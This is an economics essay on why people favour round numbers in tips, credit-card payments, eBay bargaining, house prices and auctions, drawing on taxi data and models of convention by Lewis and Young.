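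A suggested tip came to a whole dollar only by chance. The fare started at $2.50 plus a 50-cent tax, and the meter added 40 cents for every fifth of a mile or every minute in slow traffic. The table shows three rides without tolls or surcharges, with fares one meter step apart.

| Fare with tax | 20 percent suggestion | Total with that tip |
|---|---|---|
| $14.60 | $2.92 | $17.52 |
| $15.00 | $3.00 | $18.00 |
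| $15.40 | $3.08 | $18.48 |

Two taxi passengers making the same trip can see different suggested tips because one of them spent an extra minute in traffic. Cross and Zhang compared rides on which the 20 percent suggestion was a whole number of dollars with rides one step of the meter away. On the rides one step away, about 55 percent of passengers took one of the suggestions, and a whole-dollar suggestion raised that share by about 25 percentage points. The increase was 29 points when Cross and Zhang allowed for differences among drivers, dates and routes, and compared only rides with the same brand of screen and the same nearest whole dollar.

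The comparison would be misleading if drivers could steer toward whole-dollar suggestions. In that case, more suggestions would end in 0 than in 2, 4, 6 or 8 cents, but Cross and Zhang found all five endings about equally often. They also checked outcomes that a whole-dollar suggestion should not affect and found no differences.

The effect was largest for suggestions of $1 and dropped sharply at $2. Cross and Zhang could still detect it at $5, on a fare of about $25, but found no evidence of it on more expensive rides, so the taxi result may not carry over to a $42.30 dinner. It is more relevant to today's taxi rides, since *One Size Fits None* (2026) puts the median tip in New York's yellow taxis at about $2.50 to $3.00 throughout the day. The median for Uber and Lyft rides is zero, so at least half of those passengers have no tip to round.

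### Would they have tipped a whole dollar anyway?

Suppose some passengers always leave $3 on a ride of about this length. If the screen suggests $2.92, they type in $3.00 and count as rejecting the suggestion. If it suggests $3.00, they tap the button and count as accepting it. The share of passengers who accept the suggestion rises even though nobody has changed their tip.

Cross and Zhang therefore ran a stricter test. When the suggestion was $2.92, they counted passengers who tipped either $2.92 or $3.00, but when it was $3.00, they counted only those who tipped $3.00. By this measure, the share was between 72 and 75 percent when the suggestion was a few cents off a whole dollar, and a whole-dollar suggestion raised it by about 8 percentage points. The estimates range from 7.5 to 8.3 points, though the paper's text gives 8 to 9. About 70 percent of the original effect therefore came from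 passengers who would have tipped the whole dollar even if the screen had suggested a few cents more or less.

The remaining 8 points are probably an underestimate, because passengers on near-miss rides were counted if they tipped either the suggestion or $3.00, while the others had only one way to be counted. These points represent people who would have tipped some other amount but left $3.00 when the screen offered it. Many passengers who entered their own tip rounded the 20 percent figure to a nearby dollar or half dollar, usually downward, and they rounded up more often as the figure approached the next dollar. A passenger who sees $2.92 may be torn between that amount, $3.00 and $2.50, while one who sees $3.00 may be torn only between $3.00 and $2.50.

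Another test comes from VeriFone, whose taxi screens suggested tips of $2, $3 and $4 on fares under $15 until January 2012, when the company switched to 20, 25 and 30 percent. On a fare of about $10, the lowest suggestion was still about $2 and the highest was now about $3, but the amounts were usually no longer whole dollars. Compared with passengers in taxis with the other main brand of screen, VeriFone's passengers became 5 to 10 percentage points less likely to take a suggestion, and their tips fell by 0.3 to 0.4 percent of the fare. The change also replaced the $4 suggestion with one of about $2.50, which could itself have lowered tips, although fewer than 4 percent of passengers on such rides had chosen $4.

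In September 2012, the city raised each step of the meter from 40 to 50 cents, and the share of rides with a whole-dollar suggestion rose from 3 to 21 percent. Cross and Zhang estimate that the extra whole-dollar suggestions earned drivers about three-quarters of a cent per ride. Over about 170 million rides, this came to nearly $1.3 million in a year, or only about $31 per driver.

### Is it the three or the two zeros?

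Shoppers may pay more attention to the first digit of a price than to the rest, so that $2.99 feels closer to $2 than to $3. Psychologists call this *left-digit bias*, and it could explain why $3.00 is a more popular tip than $2.92. A tip that starts with a 3 might feel more generous, but it might also feel more expensive, which would make people less likely to choose it.

Cross and Zhang separated these possibilities by comparing $3.00 with the suggestions on either side of it. In a simplified version of their model, b is the satisfaction of leaving a whole amount, and L is the net effect of the first digit changing from 2 to 3. Ignoring the few cents' difference in cost, the extra appeal of $3.00 is

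- b compared with $3.08, because both begin with a 3
- b + L compared with $2.92

If the first digit mattered, the two comparisons should give different results, but the results were almost identical. A whole-dollar suggestion raised the share of passengers who took one by 24 to 30 percentage points compared with slightly higher suggestions, and by 25 to 29 points compared with slightly lower ones. L is therefore close to zero. This could be because passengers pay no special attention to the first digit, or because the effects of feeling more generous and feeling poorer cancel out.

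Cross and Zhang conclude that passengers get some satisfaction from the whole amount itself, and they describe whole numbers as "focal points" for giving. They mean an individual's own preference for round numbers, not a focal point in Schelling's sense. In an appendix, they suggest that passengers might leave whole amounts because they believe drivers prefer them. That explanation would involve someone else's preferences, but the taxi records can't show what passengers believed.

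### Do passengers want a whole total?

One comparison in the taxi records bears directly on round totals, because the two main suppliers of screens calculated suggested tips differently. Creative Mobile Technologies used the full fare, while VeriFone left out the 50-cent tax. On a Creative Mobile screen, a $3.00 suggestion went with a $15.00 fare including tax, for a total of $18.00. On a VeriFone screen, it went with a $15.00 fare before tax, for a total of $18.50.

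| Screen | Total with a whole-dollar tip | Took a suggestion on near misses | Increase with a whole-dollar suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative Mobile | Whole dollars | 49% | 33 points |
| VeriFone | Ends in 50 cents | 62% | 24 points |

The increase was about 8 points larger when the total was also a whole number. Cross and Zhang attribute at least part of this difference to the total, but acknowledge that the two screens may have differed in other ways that mattered. They argue that Creative Mobile's menu can't have been the more attractive one, since its passengers usually chose the suggested tips less often.

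That argument doesn't account for how much room there was for an increase. On the near misses, 51 percent of Creative Mobile's passengers turned down every suggestion, compared with 38 percent of VeriFone's. A whole-dollar suggestion persuaded about 64 percent of these passengers at both companies. With fewer statistical controls, the shares were 55 percent for Creative Mobile and 52 percent for VeriFone. Measured this way, the whole total made little or no difference.

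Passengers also had little reason to think about the total. The screen showed the fare and suggested tips first, and the total only after the passenger had chosen a tip. Someone who wanted an $18.00 total had to do the addition in advance, as the diners in Poughkeepsie did on paper.

### Paying off a credit card

People also round much larger payments to a recipient who doesn't care about round numbers. Sakaguchi, Gathergood and Stewart (2020), in *How Preferences for Round Numbers Affect Choices*, examined 5.6 million monthly payments on about 530,000 British credit cards in 2013 and 2014. They kept only manual payments that covered part of the balance, because someone who pays the whole balance doesn't have to choose an amount.

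About 70 percent of these partial payments had a zero as the last digit in pounds, such as £50 or £120, compared with the 10 percent expected by chance. Among payments that cleared the whole balance, fewer than 10 percent did. Of the cardholders who paid a round amount one month, 87 percent did so again the next month. Among cardholders who made partial payments for at least six months in a row, the most common pattern was £100 every month.

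The banks' minimum payments created a natural experiment. When the minimum was £99, 28 percent of people paid £100 and about 13 percent paid exactly £99. When the minimum was £101, £100 was no longer enough. About 20 percent of payments shifted to £101, and the shares paying £105 and £110 each rose by 4 to 6 percentage points. Some people who would have paid £100 therefore chose another convenient number, even though it meant paying more.

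Cardholders could have rounded the debt instead. Someone who owes £1,637.20 can pay £137.20 and be left owing exactly £1,500. Sakaguchi and colleagues found some clustering of balances at round numbers, but far less than in the payments. New purchases and interest would change a round balance, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, cardholders seem mostly to have rounded the payment they typed in, just as most of the Poughkeepsie diners rounded the tip.

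Sakaguchi and colleagues also describe an imaginary restaurant where diners round the total. When a typical bill is $36, they pay $40 and leave a $4 tip. If the restaurant raises its prices so that the bill comes to $42, some pay $50, which doubles their tip to $8. If the bill then rises to $45, they still pay $50 and their tip falls to $5. The owner might think that the service had improved and then got worse. Researchers could use this pattern to recognize round totals in receipts, because people who round the tip instead would leave much the same amount on $42 and $45.

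### Where rounding up the bill is the custom

In some countries, people learn to think about the total when they tip. The Los Angeles Times' *More for your money* (2014) advises travelers in German-speaking countries to tell the waiter how much to keep. If the bill is €41, the diner hands over €50, says "45", and gets €5 back. *How to tipping in Austria*, a guide from BOKU, a university in Vienna, recommends adding about 10 percent to bring the bill to a convenient number. According to All About Berlin's *How to tip in Germany*, most people in restaurants round up by one or two euros.

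| Advice | Bill | Total to pay | Tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles Times | €41.00 | €45 | 9.8% |
| BOKU | €9.00 | €10 | 11.1% |
| BOKU | €25.00 | €27 | 8.0% |
| All About Berlin | €16.30 | €17 or €18 | 4.3% or 10.4% |

The guide's recommended totals are all whole euros, but not always the roundest ones available. A diner with a €25 bill ends up at a less round number, because paying €30 would mean a 20 percent tip, twice what the guide recommends.

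These guides describe what people should do. Switzerland Tourism, which UBS's *Tipping Good money for a good service* quotes, suggests rounding up "to the nearest franc or to a round figure". Surveys of what people say they do give mixed results. Stadelmann (2022) found that Swiss diners round up to a whole or round number of francs more often than they apply a set percentage. ZHAW's *Le pourboire en Suisse* (2022) also describes this survey, which covered 1,179 people that September. But gfs.bern's *Studie Trinkgeld* (2022) found the opposite in an online survey of 501 people earlier that year. Just over half said they usually add a percentage, most often 10 percent, and only a quarter said they round.

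The two methods overlap, which may explain the disagreement. Someone who follows the Austrian advice works out roughly 10 percent and then rounds to a convenient total, so they could truthfully say that they tip by percentage or that they round. People may also misjudge what influences their tips, as they do with the quality of service. Russell (2026), in *Survey*, reports that only 9 percent of 500 American adults named suggested tips on a payment screen as one of the main influences on their tips, while 31 percent named a personal rule or habit. Yet most of the New York taxi passengers in 2012 chose a suggested tip.

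The way people pay may weaken the custom of rounding the bill. In Stadelmann's survey, 26 percent of people paid the bill without cash but left the tip in cash, so no single payment showed the total. Some also said the coins in their wallet affected how much they tipped. In April 2025, ZHAW surveyed another 1,000 people in Switzerland and found that cash was still the preferred way to tip, though cashless tips were becoming more common, especially among younger guests.

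## Do round numbers coordinate people, or do people simply like them?

Drivers stop the gas pump at whole dollars, and taxi passengers are drawn to whole-dollar tips, although neither has anyone to match. They simply like round numbers. To show that round numbers also coordinate people, researchers need to compare people who are trying to match each other with people who aren't, as Mehta and colleagues did for choices of flowers and colors.

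Suppose 30 percent of diners paying a $42.30 bill alone bring the total to $50.00, and 30 percent also do so when they share the bill with a silent friend. A liking for round numbers would explain both figures, because the friend made no difference. If 60 percent did so with a friend, liking would still explain the first 30 points, but something else would have to explain the rest.

The two explanations can also work together. Ann may not care about round numbers, but if she knows that Ben likes them, she has a reason to aim for $50.00. A widespread liking for round numbers could therefore make a round total a focal point. Evidence that people like round numbers doesn't count against coordination, but it isn't enough to establish it.

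Researchers don't always distinguish coordinating on round numbers from simply liking them. In *Loss Aversion in Housing Sales Prices*, Ross and Zhou (2021) apply the term "focal point bias" to home sellers who had originally borrowed a round amount. They treat this bias as a personal trait and relate it to loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. The sellers didn't need to match anyone else's choice, so the trait is a preference for round numbers.

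People may also choose round numbers for other reasons, and each reason predicts something different.

| Explanation | Why a person chooses a round number | Where it should show up |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | It is satisfying in itself | Even when nobody else's choice matters |
| Coordination | Others are likely to choose it too | More strongly when people gain by matching |
| Easier arithmetic | It saves effort | Most strongly when little depends on the choice |
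| Less change | It saves handling coins | Only in cash payments |
| Signal | It shows the other side something | In how the other side responds |

The last explanation comes from research on bargaining. In *Conciliatory counteroffers and attributions of knowledge in negotiations*, Mason, Lee and colleagues observe that people habitually open with round prices. The researchers test whether a more precise opening offer changes the negotiation. In a 2013 radio interview, Malia Mason advised people buying a used car to offer $5,225 or $4,885 instead of $5,000, because a precise figure suggests that the buyer knows what the car is worth.

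### Deciding alone and with a partner

*Essays on Round-Number Effects and Moral Balancing* (Schlereth, 2025) describes an experiment with Alexander Lauf that directly compares liking round numbers with using them to coordinate. In December 2020, 924 US residents took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each made ten decisions. The first turn began with 30 offers, from 100 to 1,067 points in nearly equal steps. Ten were multiples of 100, and the other 20 were non-round numbers such as 233. A computer drew one offer at random, and the participant accepted or refused it. After every turn the three highest offers were removed, so holding out for a better one became riskier.

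At the end, the computer picked one of the ten turns at random, so every decision could affect a participant's pay. Participants earned a tenth of a cent per point for the first offer they had accepted on or after that turn, plus a fixed $1.50.

Half of the participants played alone. The other 462 each had an anonymous partner who saw the same offers in the same order, and the two won only the first offer that both had accepted. Partners could not communicate or see each other's decisions.

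People playing alone accepted about 62 percent of uneven offers and 60 percent of round ones. Round offers were slightly smaller on average, at 550 points in the first turn compared with 600 for uneven ones, so someone who cared only about money would accept them less often. When Lauf and Schlereth adjusted for the size of each offer relative to the largest one still available, people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to accept a round offer. This is good evidence that people like round numbers, or at least accept them out of a habit that doesn't depend on having a partner.

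If round numbers also helped partners coordinate, this advantage should have been larger in pairs. The advantage in pairs was 3.5 points, and given the uncertainty, it could be anywhere from about 5 points smaller to 3 points larger than when people were alone. Across all participants, having a partner made no detectable difference.

Lauf and Schlereth then split the offers into four ranges by relative size and the participants into women and men. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of round offers that people accepted, and the second is the share of uneven offers that they accepted.

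| Offer as a share of the largest available | Women alone | Women with a partner | Men alone | Men with a partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 32% | 35%, 40% | 50%, 40% | 39%, 38% | 35%, 31% |
| 32 to 55% | 47%, 45% | 54%, 51% | 49%, 50% | 53%, 53% |
| 55 to 77% | 71%, 63% | 69%, 73% | 69%, 66% | 70%, 68% |
| 77 to 100% | 84%, 74% | 84%, 81% | 81%, 77% | 82%, 78% |

Women playing alone favored round numbers only among the better offers, while women playing with a partner favored them only among the worst. In the lowest range, having a partner raised women's acceptance of round offers from 35 to 50 percent and left their acceptance of uneven offers at 40 percent. Lauf and Schlereth estimate that pairing increased the appeal of round offers relative to uneven ones by 15.7 percentage points in this range, a difference at least as large as chance alone would produce about one time in 28 (p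 = 0.035). They conclude that people favor round numbers among good offers because they like them, and among poor offers because round numbers help them coordinate.

I put little weight on the second half of that conclusion. The result rests on 646 of the 9,240 decisions, and the researchers focused on women after seeing that the pattern in the whole sample came mostly from them. With four ranges and two sexes, there were eight possible comparisons. If these were independent and a partner never made a difference, at least one would still have a p-value of 0.035 or less about a quarter of the time. The corresponding estimate for men is 3.5 points, but both estimates are too imprecise to show that women and men differ.

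The other ranges don't support the coordination explanation. In the second-lowest range, people accepted about half of all offers, so a player had little idea what the partner would do. A focal point should be useful there, but having a partner changed the advantage of round offers by less than a point for either sex. In the third range, having a partner reduced women's advantage for round offers by about 12 points, also a statistically significant effect. Schlereth suggests that having a partner made women calculate more carefully, which removed their bias toward round numbers. That may be so, but having a partner made people less drawn to round numbers in one range and more drawn to them in another, and both explanations came after the results.

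The game itself also gives players little reason to use round numbers to coordinate. Suppose that an offer is worth x points and that Ann expects to win w points if she waits. Ben accepts the offer with probability p. If Ann refuses, she gets w on average. If she accepts, she gets

px + (1 − p)w

which is better than refusing by p(x − w). This is positive if the offer is worth more than waiting and negative if it is worth less, whatever p is. For example, if the offer is 200 points and waiting is worth 400, Ann should refuse it even if she is certain that Ben will accept it because it is round. If he refuses, her own answer makes no difference.

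Ann's beliefs about Ben do affect how much waiting is worth, because a fussy partner makes agreement on a later offer less likely. This may be why people in pairs accepted uneven offers slightly more often. But a computer draws the later offers at random, so she can't use the roundness of the current offer to predict them. By contrast, when Ann and Ben each put cash in a folder, how much she should put in depends directly on how much he puts in. The experiment is therefore weak evidence on whether round numbers coordinate people, and its null result for the whole sample doesn't show that they would fail to do so where matching matters more.

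### Asking prices and final prices on eBay

In bargaining, unlike in the experiment, people choose the numbers themselves and respond to each other's choices. On eBay, a seller who turns on the "Best Offer" option names a price, and buyers can pay it or propose another. The seller can then accept, refuse or make a counteroffer.

Schlereth examined 11.1 million completed negotiations of this kind from 2012 and 2013. He counted a price as round if it was a multiple of $5 up to $50, of $10 up to $100, or of $50 up to $1,000. Of the opening prices, 15.4 percent were round, compared with 41.2 percent of the final ones. After controlling for the item's type and condition, negotiations that ended at a round price were about 53 minutes shorter. The average negotiation lasted more than 17 hours. When Schlereth repeated the analysis with prices a dollar higher, such as $21 and $51, the time saving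 was too small to distinguish from chance.

In at least half of these sales, the seller accepted the buyer's first offer, so the two never haggled their way to a round number. The buyer chose the price, and the seller only had to find it good enough. The median opening price was $39.99, a typical shop price, and buyers have little reason to end their own offers in 99 cents. Their habits could account for much of the rise in round prices even if they never thought about what the seller would find obvious.

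The shorter negotiations don't settle the question either, because round numbers may speed up each person's decision separately. In the experiment, people took an average of 9.1 seconds to decide on a round offer and 10.2 seconds on an uneven one. Schlereth concludes that the eBay data are consistent with liking, coordination or both. The convenience of making change can't explain the data, since nobody on eBay has to count it out.

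Backus, Blake and Tadelis propose in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling* (2016) that a round asking price is a signal. They studied 10.5 million collectibles, such as coins and stamps, listed on eBay for between $50 and $550. Items listed at a multiple of $100 drew offers 8 to 12 percent lower than items at nearby prices, but were 15 to 25 percent more likely to sell. An earlier draft, *Cheap Talk, Round Numbers, and the Economics of Negotiation* (2015), reports that the offers also came 6 to 11 days sooner.

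A seller who asks $200 might therefore get higher offers by asking $198. Many sellers, including some of the most experienced, ask for $200 anyway. Backus and colleagues argue that a round price signals that the seller is eager for a deal and open to a lower offer. Impatient sellers gain from this because more buyers contact them, while patient sellers would rather wait for more money and have no reason to copy the signal. In line with this, sellers who listed at round prices were more likely to accept a given offer, and they made less aggressive counteroffers when they refused one.

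Items with round prices may have been worse in some way that buyers could see and the researchers couldn't. To check, Backus and colleagues used British listings that also appeared in American searches. The website converted pounds to dollars, so an item with a round price in pounds had an uneven price in dollars. Buyers in both countries saw the same item, but only the British saw a round number, so comparing the two groups let the researchers separate the effect of roundness from the quality of the item.

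A signal like this requires some shared understanding, because a seller gains by using it only if buyers know what it means. But a $200 asking price leads buyers to offer less than $200, whereas the buyer and seller would converge on $200 if it were a focal point for the price. A diner's round total also differs from an asking price because it ends the transaction.

Researchers disagree about what the signal means. The 2015 draft rejects the idea that round prices come from sellers who don't know what their items are worth. Such sellers would want to collect more offers, so they should take longer to sell, but sellers who used round prices sold sooner. In *The Numbers Game*, a study of American homes, Mateen, Qian and colleagues instead interpret a round listing price, such as $350,000, as a sign of an inexperienced or uninformed seller. They report that round prices attract more aggressive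 counteroffers and that uneven prices, such as $351,432, lead to higher final prices. The signal could mean different things in the two markets, since someone who sells stamps every week learns far more about prices than someone who sells a house once in twenty years.

### Houses that sell for $350,000

Home sales are stronger evidence of coordination because two sides negotiate the price, and a few thousand dollars is a lot to pay for a convenient number. Pope, Pope and Sydnor (2015), in *Focal points and bargaining in housing markets*, found that American sale prices cluster sharply at round numbers, especially multiples of $50,000. They argue that neither convenience nor the sellers' listing prices can easily explain the clustering, and conclude that round numbers can serve as focal points.

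According to Schlereth, homes that sold at round prices had rarely been listed at them. If a home is listed at $359,900 and sells for $350,000, the seller didn't propose the round number at the start, so the attraction to it must have arisen during the negotiation. Schlereth also cites Chava and Yao (2017), who found that 40 percent of listing prices in 14 large American metropolitan areas ended in 900, but only 9 percent of final prices did.

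That still leaves open who introduced the round number, and why. *Do Rounding-Off Heuristics Matter?* (2023) uses confidential records of individual offers on American homes. Sellers' listing prices clustered at numbers such as $349,999, while buyers' offers and final prices clustered at round numbers. Some of the rounding therefore happened when a buyer decided what to offer, before the two sides had agreed on a price. The buyer may have chosen $350,000 because the seller would see it as a natural stopping place, which is how Schelling interpreted the price of a car. Or the buyer may have thought in steps of $10,000 and never considered the seller's view.

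To tell coordination from a liking for round numbers, a researcher would need to know what buyers expected sellers to accept, or to compare buyers' offers with the amounts they would choose if sellers couldn't refuse. Sale prices alone don't provide this information. Pope and colleagues make a good case against simple convenience, but buyers and sellers who each like round numbers would also produce a spike in sales at $350,000.

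German home sales show that the attraction of round numbers depends on where people live. *Round-Number Effects in Real Estate Prices* (Englmaier, Roider and colleagues, 2023) examines these sales, and Schlereth, a co-author, gives the results for 5.38 million of them between 2003 and 2022. Prices clustered at multiples of €5,000, €10,000 and €50,000. Nearly seven times as many homes sold at €400,000 as the researchers would expect if round numbers had no effect.

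German home prices that were multiples of €25,000 but not of €50,000, such as €425,000, were no more common than other multiples of €5,000. American prices did cluster at multiples of $25,000. The researchers' explanation is that Americans are used to thinking in quarters and have a quarter-dollar coin, while the euro has no equivalent. Schelling's theory would predict this difference, since people can coordinate only on what their partners will also notice. We would also expect it if people simply like the numbers they grew up with, so the German result doesn't favor either explanation.

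Among German apartments that people bought to live in, 35.5 percent sold for a multiple of €5,000, compared with about a quarter of those bought to rent out. Landlords presumably have more experience and a clearer idea of what an apartment is worth. If round prices were mainly a good way of reaching agreement, experienced buyers should have no reason to avoid them. The difference fits better with the idea that people use round numbers instead of calculating carefully, although landlords may also bargain with a different kind of seller.

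### Bidding when nobody wants to match

Auctions are a cleaner test because bidders have no use for a focal point. A bidder who thinks a rival will offer €20 should offer €21. If people still bid round numbers, coordination can't be the reason.

van Oldeniel, Snyder and Soetevent (2025), in *Round Bidding in Auctions*, examined 678,449 auctions on Vakantie Veilingen, a Dutch website that sells items such as concert tickets and headphones. Bidders could offer only whole euros, so one possible bid in five was a multiple of five. Such bids made up 31 percent of the total. Among winning bids, multiples of five were 92 percent more common than ordinary numbers nearby.

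The site auctioned the same items repeatedly, so the researchers could compare what different winners paid for the same item. Winners who had bid a multiple of five paid about €1 to €2 more than winners with ordinary uneven bids. A winning bid of €50 was on average €3.20 above the item's usual price, while a winning bid of €51 was only €1.48 above it. This overpayment argues against another possible explanation, that bidders set themselves a round budget and stick to it, because a budget should hold bids down.

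The timing of bids helps show whether people choose round numbers because they like them or because it saves effort. Most auctions are won in the last five seconds, when rivals have no time to respond. Someone who enjoys paying a round price should care most about rounding then, because only winning bids are paid. Someone who is avoiding a calculation should round more in the early stage, when a bid is unlikely to win and there is less reason to work out the best amount. Multiples of five were about 99 percent more common than ordinary numbers in the early stage and 82 percent more common in the last five seconds. This modest difference suggests that bidders round to save effort, which is also the explanation van Oldeniel and colleagues favor.

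Bidders also used round numbers less as they gained experience. A bidder who moved from the least experienced quarter to the most experienced became 3.8 percentage points less likely to win with a multiple of five and paid over a euro less for a given item. In the last five seconds of an auction, bids one euro above a multiple of five were 22 percent more common than other non-round bids, perhaps because some bidders had learned to outbid those who round.

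Van Oldeniel and colleagues estimate that about 21 percent of bidders have a bias toward round numbers, which costs them nearly a tenth of what they could expect to gain. They simulated auctions for each of the 100 most common items and looked for the mix of bidders that best reproduced the real winning bids. The estimate depends on their simplifying assumption that a biased bidder always bids a multiple of five. It also describes people who lose money by rounding, whereas a diner who likes a $50.00 total loses at most a few cents by choosing it over a nearby amount, and so has much less reason to unlearn the habit.

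## How does a tipping convention arise and last without an agreement?

Diners who round out of habit could develop a shared custom without ever agreeing on one. In *Convention*, Lewis explained that people may first make matching choices by luck, by agreement, or because one option stands out. Their success becomes a precedent, which makes the next choice easier to predict.

Suppose Ann and Ben share a $42.30 bill without discussing it, and each happens to put in $25. When they get the same bill a week later, $50.00 stands out because they reached it last time. This is why Lewis treated precedent as a kind of salience. In his simplest case, Ann should put in $25 again if she is more than 50 percent sure that Ben will, even if she feels no pull toward last week's total. She needs more confidence if trying for $50.00 and missing would be especially bad.

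### Which precedent applies?

No two situations are exactly alike, so people who follow a precedent have to decide what the new case has in common with the old one. Suppose I telephoned you yesterday, the line went dead, and I called back. If you telephone me today and the line goes dead again, the precedent could be that I call back or that the original caller does. Lewis thought more cases usually settle the matter, because after many calls, some mine and some yours, only one of these rules will fit them all.

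Ann and Ben may not be so lucky. Suppose they have shared three dinners.

| Bill | Total they left | Tip | Share of the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| $42.30 | $50 | $7.70 | 18.2% |
| $29.80 | $35 | $5.20 | 17.4% |
| $67.50 | $80 | $12.50 | 18.5% |

In Ann and Ben's three successes, every total was a multiple of five and every tip was about 18 percent. If the next bill is $52.40, no total fits both patterns, so they can't tell from those successes which pattern to follow.

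The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) describes a dispute about this problem. The philosopher Brian Skyrms argues that chance, not salience, determines which convention a group ends up with. Sugden replies that people can learn a convention from experience only if they extend past patterns in the same way, which requires something like salience. Ann and Ben's trouble with the fourth bill supports Sugden's view.

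A precedent can guide people even if it never happened. In Lewis's example, I tell you about people who lost each other in the subway and met again at Charles Street. If we lose each other in the subway the next day, we may both go to Charles Street, whether or not the story was true. Similarly, two tourists who have read the same advice to round a €41 bill up to €45 can expect each other to pay that total, even if few locals tip that way. *The Evolution of Social Norms* (Young, 2015) describes how Alfred Winslow Jones, who originated hedge funds in the 1940s, justified his 20 percent share of the profits by claiming that Phoenician merchants had charged the same. That share remained the industry standard for decades.

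### Is rounding the total already a convention?

Lewis called a regular way of acting a *convention* only if people follow it and expect one another to follow it. They must have roughly the same preferences about the possible outcomes, and each must want everyone to conform as long as nearly everyone does. There must also be another way of acting that they would have followed on the same terms. All of this must be common knowledge. Lewis allowed occasional exceptions.

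Round totals in the United States don't meet this definition. At most about a quarter of the diners in Poughkeepsie left a round total, and a diner who rounds has little reason to care whether the next table does. Some philosophers think Lewis's requirement that people want others to conform is too strict. Wayne Davis, for example, points out that fashions are conventions even though we don't usually care how other people dress. But even without that requirement, too few diners round for the practice to count as a convention.

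Lewis expected conventions to turn into norms, because someone who breaks one acts against other people's wishes as well as their own. In *The normativity of Lewis conventions*, Guala (2013) argues that Lewis's theory still misses an important aspect of real conventions, since it doesn't require people to feel that they *ought* to conform. People clearly do feel that they ought to tip. A server may resent a diner who leaves nothing, but is unlikely to resent one who leaves a total of $49.64 instead of $50.00.

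A single diner could also have a convention. *Convention for One* (2026) argues that individuals often develop arbitrary patterns of behavior that coordinate their past and future selves. For example, someone who always brings restaurant totals to a whole dollar can spot a wrong charge on a card statement, but only if all the earlier charges followed the same rule. The British cardholders who paid a round amount month after month may have had a similar private rule. One person's long run of round amounts can therefore reflect this kind of coordination without being evidence of what that person expects of anyone else.

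### Learning from a few examples

In *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), the economist H. Peyton Young showed that people can learn to play a coordination game without common knowledge and with only a little rationality. Cosma Shalizi describes how the people in the model choose in a review of Young's later book.

1. They remember only a limited number of recent rounds.
2. Each person draws a random sample of those rounds and uses it to estimate what others are likely to do.
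3. Each person makes the choice that does best against that estimate.
4. Occasionally someone does something else, out of stubbornness, say, or carelessness.

Suppose that many pairs of friends in a town share $42.30 bills, and that each diner aims for a total of either $49 or $50. Before going out, each asks three people what they aimed for last week and picks the more common answer. If a share *p* of last week's diners aimed for $50, the chance that at least two of the three say $50 is

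*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

If 60 percent aimed for $50 in the first week, this formula gives the following shares.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diners aiming for $50 | 60% | 65% | 72% | 80% | 90% | 97% |

A slight lean toward round totals becomes a nearly universal custom in six weeks. The lean could come just from some people's fondness for zeros, and most of the diners who join the custom don't need to like round numbers. If only 40 percent had aimed for $50 at the start, the town would have settled on $49 just as quickly.

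The custom can survive mistakes. If one diner in ten ignores the answers and picks a total at random, the share aiming for $50 levels off at about 94 percent. In a small group, though, several mistakes in a row can produce samples that favor the other total, and the custom can switch. Young's theory therefore predicts long stable periods with rare, rapid changes. Over the long run, when mistakes are very rare, one convention typically prevails almost all the time. The theory doesn't determine whether that would be $49 or $50, because the two totals work equally well for the friends.

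The example also gives diners information they seldom have. Ann sees what Ben puts in the folder, but she rarely learns what strangers leave.

### A naming game with no favorite

Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, tested whether a large group can settle on a convention when its members interact only in pairs. They recruited players online and showed them all the same picture of a face. In each round, two paired players had 20 seconds to type a name for it. If the names matched, each player earned 50 cents. If not, each lost 25 cents, unless they had no money to lose. Each then saw the partner's answer and moved on to another partner. Players didn't know how many people were playing and earned nothing for agreement across the whole group.

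The experimenters varied who could meet whom. In some groups the players formed a ring and met only their four nearest neighbors. In others each player had four randomly assigned partners, and in the rest anyone could meet anyone.

| Possible partners | Group sizes | Average share using the most popular name at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Four nearest neighbors | 24 and 48 | 30% |
| Four random partners | 24 and 48 | 33% |
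| Anyone | 24, 48 and 96 | 96% |

In the groups of 24 where anyone could meet anyone, more than 60 percent of the players were using the same name by round 12, and all of them were by round 22, including players who had never met. The single group of 96 agreed about as fast. Every player from these groups who answered a survey afterward knew the winning name, but none knew how many people were using it.

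Players on the ring did better at first because they kept meeting the same people. In some groups they matched half the time by the fourth round. But each neighborhood settled on its own name, so players at the borders kept failing to match. After 25 rounds the success rate was still no higher than 75 percent.

Centola and Baronchelli tried to keep focal points out of their game. Players who could type any name suggested more different names than there were players. In two other games, players chose from the ten most popular American girls' names of 2012, listed in a different order for each person, and the results were the same. The winning names therefore seem to have won by chance. A round total might spread faster because it would start with an advantage that none of these names had, but the experiment didn't test that.

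Friends who always eat together are more like the players on the ring. They can quickly form a habit of rounding to $50, and the friends at the next table can form a different one. Diners also lack the reward for matching and the look at a partner's answer after every round, which made the game work for strangers.

### Can round totals stop tips from shrinking?

A tipping custom also has to survive people's wish to save money. In the simplified version of Azar's model, the expected tip shrinks because diners can cut their tips by very small amounts. Suppose instead that diners consider only certain totals, such as multiples of five dollars. This assumption is an illustration and not part of Azar's model.

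When everyone leaves the expected tip, a diner who drops by one step of *s* dollars saves *s* and suffers discomfort worth *as*², where *a* again measures how much the diner minds. Dropping pays only if *s* is greater than *as*², which means that

*s* < 1/*a*

With *a* = 0.4, as in the earlier example, the limit is $2.50. If everyone brings the $42.30 bill to $50, the choices look like this.

| Step | Next total down | Saving | Discomfort | What the diner does |
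|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $49 | $1.00 | $0.40 | Drops |
| $2 | $48 | $2.00 | $1.60 | Drops |
| $5 | $45 | $5.00 | $10.00 | Stays at $50 |

With $1 steps, the customary total falls to $49, then $48, and so on until the tip is less than a dollar. With $5 steps, it stays at $50, but it would also stay at $45 or $55 if people expected one of those totals. The $5 steps therefore make tipping a coordination game again, with several possible customs.

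A diner can still leave $49, so the $5 steps hold only if other totals don't come to mind or the diner dislikes them enough. In this example, a diner can gain at most 62.5 cents by choosing a total between the steps, so a liking for round totals worth more than that would keep the custom in place.

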